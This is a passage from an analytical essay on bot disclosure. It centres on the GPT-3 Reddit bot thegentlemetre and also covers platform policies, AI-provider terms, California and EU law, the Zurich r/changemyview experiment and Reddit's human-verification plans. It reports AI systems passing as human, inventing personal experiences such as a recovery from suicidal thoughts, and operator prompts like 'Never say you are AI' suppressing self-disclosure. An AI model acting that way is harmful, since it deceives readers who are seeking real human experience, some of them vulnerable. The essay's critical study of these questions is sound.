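Bot disclosure means telling people that an account or text is automated. It informs readers, whereas quotas and captchas limit how much text reaches a forum. With such a notice, thegentlemetre could have kept posting, and AskReddit's readers could have decided for themselves how to take its posts.

### Forms of disclosure

The simplest way to tell people that they are reading a bot is to label the account. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bottiquette, a set of guidelines written by Reddit users that encourages developers to put the word "bot" in the username. Naming the account thegentlemetre_bot would have been enough to follow this advice. But the Bottiquette was only advisory, and it is unclear whether Reddit itself required bots to identify themselves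 in 2020.

Someone who only wanted to show off GPT-3 could have done so openly and would probably still have had an audience. Sun and colleagues found a burst of posts in late 2020 and early 2021 from undisguised bots built on GPT-2, which replied to one another on forums such as r/SubSimulatorGPT2.

A label can also go on each text, which helps when people quote a comment elsewhere or don't look at the username. Thegentlemetre came close to this by accident when the stray tag "Phil. AI:" appeared in its answer about Cthulhu. Ayfer could have ended every essay with a line naming GPT-3, though a careful account holder would have deleted that line.

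Disclosure can also mean a truthful answer when someone asks. This works only if a reader asks, the question reaches the model and its output is truthful. The bot took its prompts from AskReddit's questions, and nothing on record suggests that it passed readers' replies to GPT-3.

In *REALITYTEST*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) studied how people ask whether they are talking to a human and how that question is answered. They showed 784 people in 49 countries the end of a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question might offend a real match. Asking a real person whether they were a bot would be even crueller on a thread about suicidal thoughts.

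The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. The share of answers in which a model clearly said it was an AI ranged from 8% to 92%, with GPT-4o at 13% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 92%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did.

Operators could also suppress this honesty. In a further test of the best text and speech models, Gausen and colleagues added the instruction "Never say you are AI", and disclosure fell to between 3 and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% with no role or instruction to below 5%. A model's honesty about itself therefore gives people little protection from an operator who wants to deceive them, though it is useful when the operator is careless.

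The weakest disclosure rule is a ban on claiming to be human, because an account can comply by saying nothing about itself. Such a ban would allow the bot's story about people living in elevator shafts, which contains no claim about its author, but not its account of surviving suicidal thoughts. Other answers are harder to classify. When a thread asked what scared people more than dying, Cuthbertson reported, the bot answered that "nothing really scares me". A program could reasonably write that, but readers would still have assumed that a person had written it.

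### What a label would have changed

If the bot had been visibly labeled, the people who replied to its answer about suicidal thoughts would have known that the recovery it described never happened. Some might still have upvoted the advice, but they would have had no reason to offer sympathy. Anyone reading the thread for evidence that people get through such periods could have moved on to an answer from a person who had.

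Oda and colleagues found that Reddit users were significantly more likely to reply to an account that looked human than to one that was plainly a bot. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they used two accounts to give small awards to randomly chosen users. The human-looking account opened its messages with "Hi, Reddit stranger" and the other with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The direction of the effect probably carries over to thegentlemetre, but its size may not, because the experiment left out mental health forums and an award matters much less than a story about suicide.

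A label identifying a bot has to be where people will see it. A note on thegentlemetre's profile page would have reached only the few readers who clicked on the username.

A label would not have made the bot's answer on the suicide thread suitable either. Willison (2025), in *28 posts tagged “reddit”*, recalls that Meta's AI bots joined Facebook groups and wrote things like "I have a child who is also 2e" ("2e" describes gifted children with a disability). Meta had clearly labelled those posts, so parents could tell that there was no child, but they had asked for real experiences and still got an invented one. It would have been better for the bot not to answer the suicide thread.

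### Who should have told them

The account holder had the clearest duty to tell readers it was a bot, because only this person knew, while it was running, both that GPT-3 was writing the answers and that they were going to AskReddit. The account holder could easily have done so with a line in the profile or a different username.

Ayfer had told his own users that they were reading an AI's text, if only by naming the service Philosopher AI. He could not label the Reddit comments, because he didn't control the site or know about the account. He could have added a signature to the text as a precaution against misuse, but the account holder would still have needed to be honest about where the comments came from.

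OpenAI was further removed from the readers, but it could make disclosure a condition of using GPT-3 and require developers to pass that condition on to their users. Reddit could create a standard label for bots and require them to display it. It was also the only company involved that could put a notice next to the comments, although it first had to know that the account was a bot.

### Company rules and the people they bind

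OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* would have covered most of what went wrong. It required people who posted the models' output on social media to review each text by hand, attribute it to themselves or their company, and mark it as AI-generated in a way nobody could reasonably miss. Thegentlemetre had no named author or AI label, and the stray tags suggest that nobody reviewed its answers. The policy is undated, so it may not have existed in October 2020.

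AI21, an Israeli company that sells access to its language models, set different rules. The version of its *Responsible use* online in August 2024 required developers to ensure that no generated text went automatically to a public site where more than 100 people might see it. They also had to ensure that the first human to read a text did not think a human had written it. The GPT-3 bot would have broken both rules. AskReddit had far more than 100 readers, and if the account holder wasn't reading the posts, the first human to see each one was an AskReddit reader.

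But the bot would have met those two rules if the account holder had read each answer before clicking "post". AI21 gave the example of a copywriting tool, whose users must know that the text is machine-written but may present it as their own. By that reasoning, the account holder could have posted the answers without telling AskReddit's readers that a machine wrote them. AI21 separately banned spreading misinformation, which might have covered the invented recovery. The two rules on publication mainly restricted unreviewed text, and they protected the tool's user better than the public.

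OpenAI (2023) took a third approach in its terms of use of 14 March 2023, which forbade users to represent output as human-generated when it was not. This is the ban on claiming to be human, and it has the weakness already described. It is debatable whether someone who posts output from an ordinary-looking account, without comment, is representing it as human-generated.

All these rules bind only people who have an agreement with OpenAI. The account holder had broken into someone else's app and may never have seen or accepted OpenAI's terms. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI could end a customer's access at once for a serious breach, but the customer here would have been Ayfer. Cutting him off would have stopped the bot, but it would also have punished the one person in the chain who was trying to prevent it.

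### The law in California and the European Union

A law can apply to people who never accepted a company's terms. California's bot law took effect on 1 July 2019, more than a year before the posts. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if whoever uses the bot intends to deceive that person about the message's content in order to encourage a commercial sale or influence a vote in an election. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, and the law imposes no duty on platforms.

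Thegentlemetre almost certainly fell outside California's 2019 law. It was automated, and some of its readers were surely in California, but nobody has reported that it advertised anything or took a side in an election. Its most troubling comment, on suicidal thoughts, is one of the clearest examples of what the law leaves out. Gausen and colleagues write that California now requires AI systems to disclose what they are, a much broader rule than the 2019 law.

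The EU's AI Act did not exist in 2020. The transparency duties in its Article 50 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Providers, who develop AI systems, must design those meant to interact directly with people so that the people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Deployers, who use the systems, must disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

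If the same thing happened today, Ayfer could argue that his app's visitors knew it was an AI and that he had not built it to talk to AskReddit. The account holder might not have to disclose the bot either, because tall tales and shopping advice are hardly information on matters of public interest, and the Act does not count someone as a deployer for personal, non-professional use. A regulator could answer that connecting the app to Reddit created a new system and made the account holder its provider. That argument seems sound to the extent that the bot was built to converse with strangers, but it has not been tested on facts like these. It would also matter whether the bot was a prank or a trial run for a business, which is not known.

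In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of existing systems more time to meet the marking duty. The proposal did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, so the delay would have made little difference to AskReddit's readers. A mark that only software can read doesn't help readers unless Reddit checks for it and shows them the result.

### The University of Zurich experiment

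The main objection to disclosure rules is that they only work on people who choose to follow them. Whoever ran thegentlemetre had already ignored Ayfer's ban on automated use, and would probably have ignored a disclosure rule too.

University researchers have also ignored disclosure rules. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, where members state an opinion and invite others to argue against it, to test whether the comments could change people's minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to Nana Bianca's *Reddit will tighten verification to keep out human-like AI bots*. Willison wrote of dozens of accounts, while the forum's moderators counted 13.

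The researchers read each comment before it was posted, which they said was to keep out anything harmful or unethical. Their prompt, which Willison quotes, told the model not to lie about facts or real events but allowed it to make up a persona and share details of past experiences. One account described an invented Hispanic wife and her parents' immigration history. Others posed as a rape victim and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

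People reviewed the bot comments on r/changemyview, which nobody had done on AskReddit, but the comments still presented invented lives as real. Human review didn't protect readers because the reviewers were part of the deception, as with Porr's GPT-3 blog.

The moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and told the forum in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that there was no need to experiment on people who had not consented. The university at first defended the work, saying it yielded important insights at minimal risk. The researchers later decided not to publish. One member, who had joined Reddit for civil debate after leaving most other social media, said they felt violated.

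A study of this kind is difficult to run with labels, because a label might change how persuasive the comments are. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers who knew that some of the comments would be machine-written. Secrecy also did not rule out other explanations for the result. Willison pointed out that debaters who are free to invent a life story, whether they are people or machines, could have an advantage over those who stick to their own.

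### Reddit's labels and human checks

Reddit has responded to rule-breakers by looking for them itself. Soon after the experiment came to light, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that the company would need to know whether users were human but never wanted to know their names, according to Administrata's copy of the same article.

Huffman gave the details on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Accounts that use automation in permitted ways get an [App] label. Reddit would continue to remove harmful bots and spam accounts, at an average of 100,000 a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Reddit would also make suspected bots easier to report, and treat comments that call an account a bot as a possible signal. In 2020, such accusations on AskReddit stayed in the threads where users made them.

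Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) explains that Reddit had previously marked only the content that apps posted, but that the labels were due to appear on account profiles from 31 March. In remarks quoted by Social Media Today, Huffman told readers that the label meant they were dealing with a machine. But PPC Land notes that a moderator who types every comment by hand and runs a script for routine tasks might also get the label.

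Reddit may ask unlabeled accounts that look automated for evidence that a human runs them. Posting speed is one of the triggers, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that an account that fails may face restrictions, though Huffman expected such checks to be rare.

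Huffman described three methods, which differ in how much they prove and how much they ask of the user:

| Method | What it can establish | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey, a login stored on a device or security key | A human probably did something | Very little; no identity document |
| Biometric service such as World ID | The user is a distinct individual | A biometric check by an outside company |
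| Government ID through an outside service | A real-world identity | An identity document, though Reddit says it would not receive the details |

Reddit prefers to begin with passkeys and would use government ID only where the law requires it, naming Britain and Australia.

An account that posts once a minute is an obvious one to check, so these measures might well have interrupted thegentlemetre within a day. But its owner was presumably human and could have touched a security key, then restarted the bot. World ID would make it harder for one person to run many accounts or to return after a ban, but thegentlemetre was a single account. All three methods test whether a person is behind an account, but AskReddit's readers needed to know whether that person had written the comment.

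Reddit has deliberately left this gap open. Huffman accepted that people will use AI to write posts, and left each forum to make its own rules. There is a sensible reason for this, since someone who uses a model to tidy up a true story about their own recovery has not deceived anyone about the recovery. But the Reddit-wide policy gives readers no way to tell that person from someone who has a model invent the whole story and then posts it.

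### The case against verification

Many Reddit users objected to any kind of verification, and some wrote that they would leave if Reddit made ID checks compulsory. They have good reason to object, since people discuss suicidal thoughts, abuse or illness on Reddit partly because their names are not attached. Reddit may promise never to see their identity documents, but people who have to show them to another company may still fear exposure and stop posting. A thread like the one where thegentlemetre misled readers would then lose some of the human answers that make it worth reading.

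Checks will also fall on people who are not bots. Graham and Carlon (2026) point out in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot* that people also post repetitively by hand. Another user said on Reddit's forum that Instagram had wrongly flagged her account as automated and had not restored it even after she sent video recordings of herself. Users also worried that opponents could report people with unpopular views as bots to force them through a check. PPC Land found no specific safeguard against this in Huffman's post.

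These objections are much stronger against compulsory checks for everyone than against asking for a passkey from an account that posts long answers every minute. Such a request reveals almost nothing about the user, but it also does almost nothing to prove that the user is human, and pressure for better proof will push Reddit towards methods that are less private.

Reddit's next step affects people who only read. In October 2026 Huffman announced that the site would become a "primarily logged-in experience" (McKay, *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*, 2026). One of his main reasons was to curb scraping and automated traffic (Slashdot, *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In*, 2026). A login requirement might have obstructed a program that collected questions without an account, but thegentlemetre had one. Someone who wants to read about suicidal thoughts without leaving a trace may also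 have to log in.

Privacy features can also protect bots. Reddit introduced a setting that lets users hide their posting history, and in January 2025 moderators complained that bot farms were using it to conceal coordinated activity. One moderator suggested making accounts wait a year before they could use the setting. It protects a person who has written about a suicide attempt on one forum and their home town on another. It would also have protected thegentlemetre, because Winston recognised GPT-3 by reading the account's old answers.
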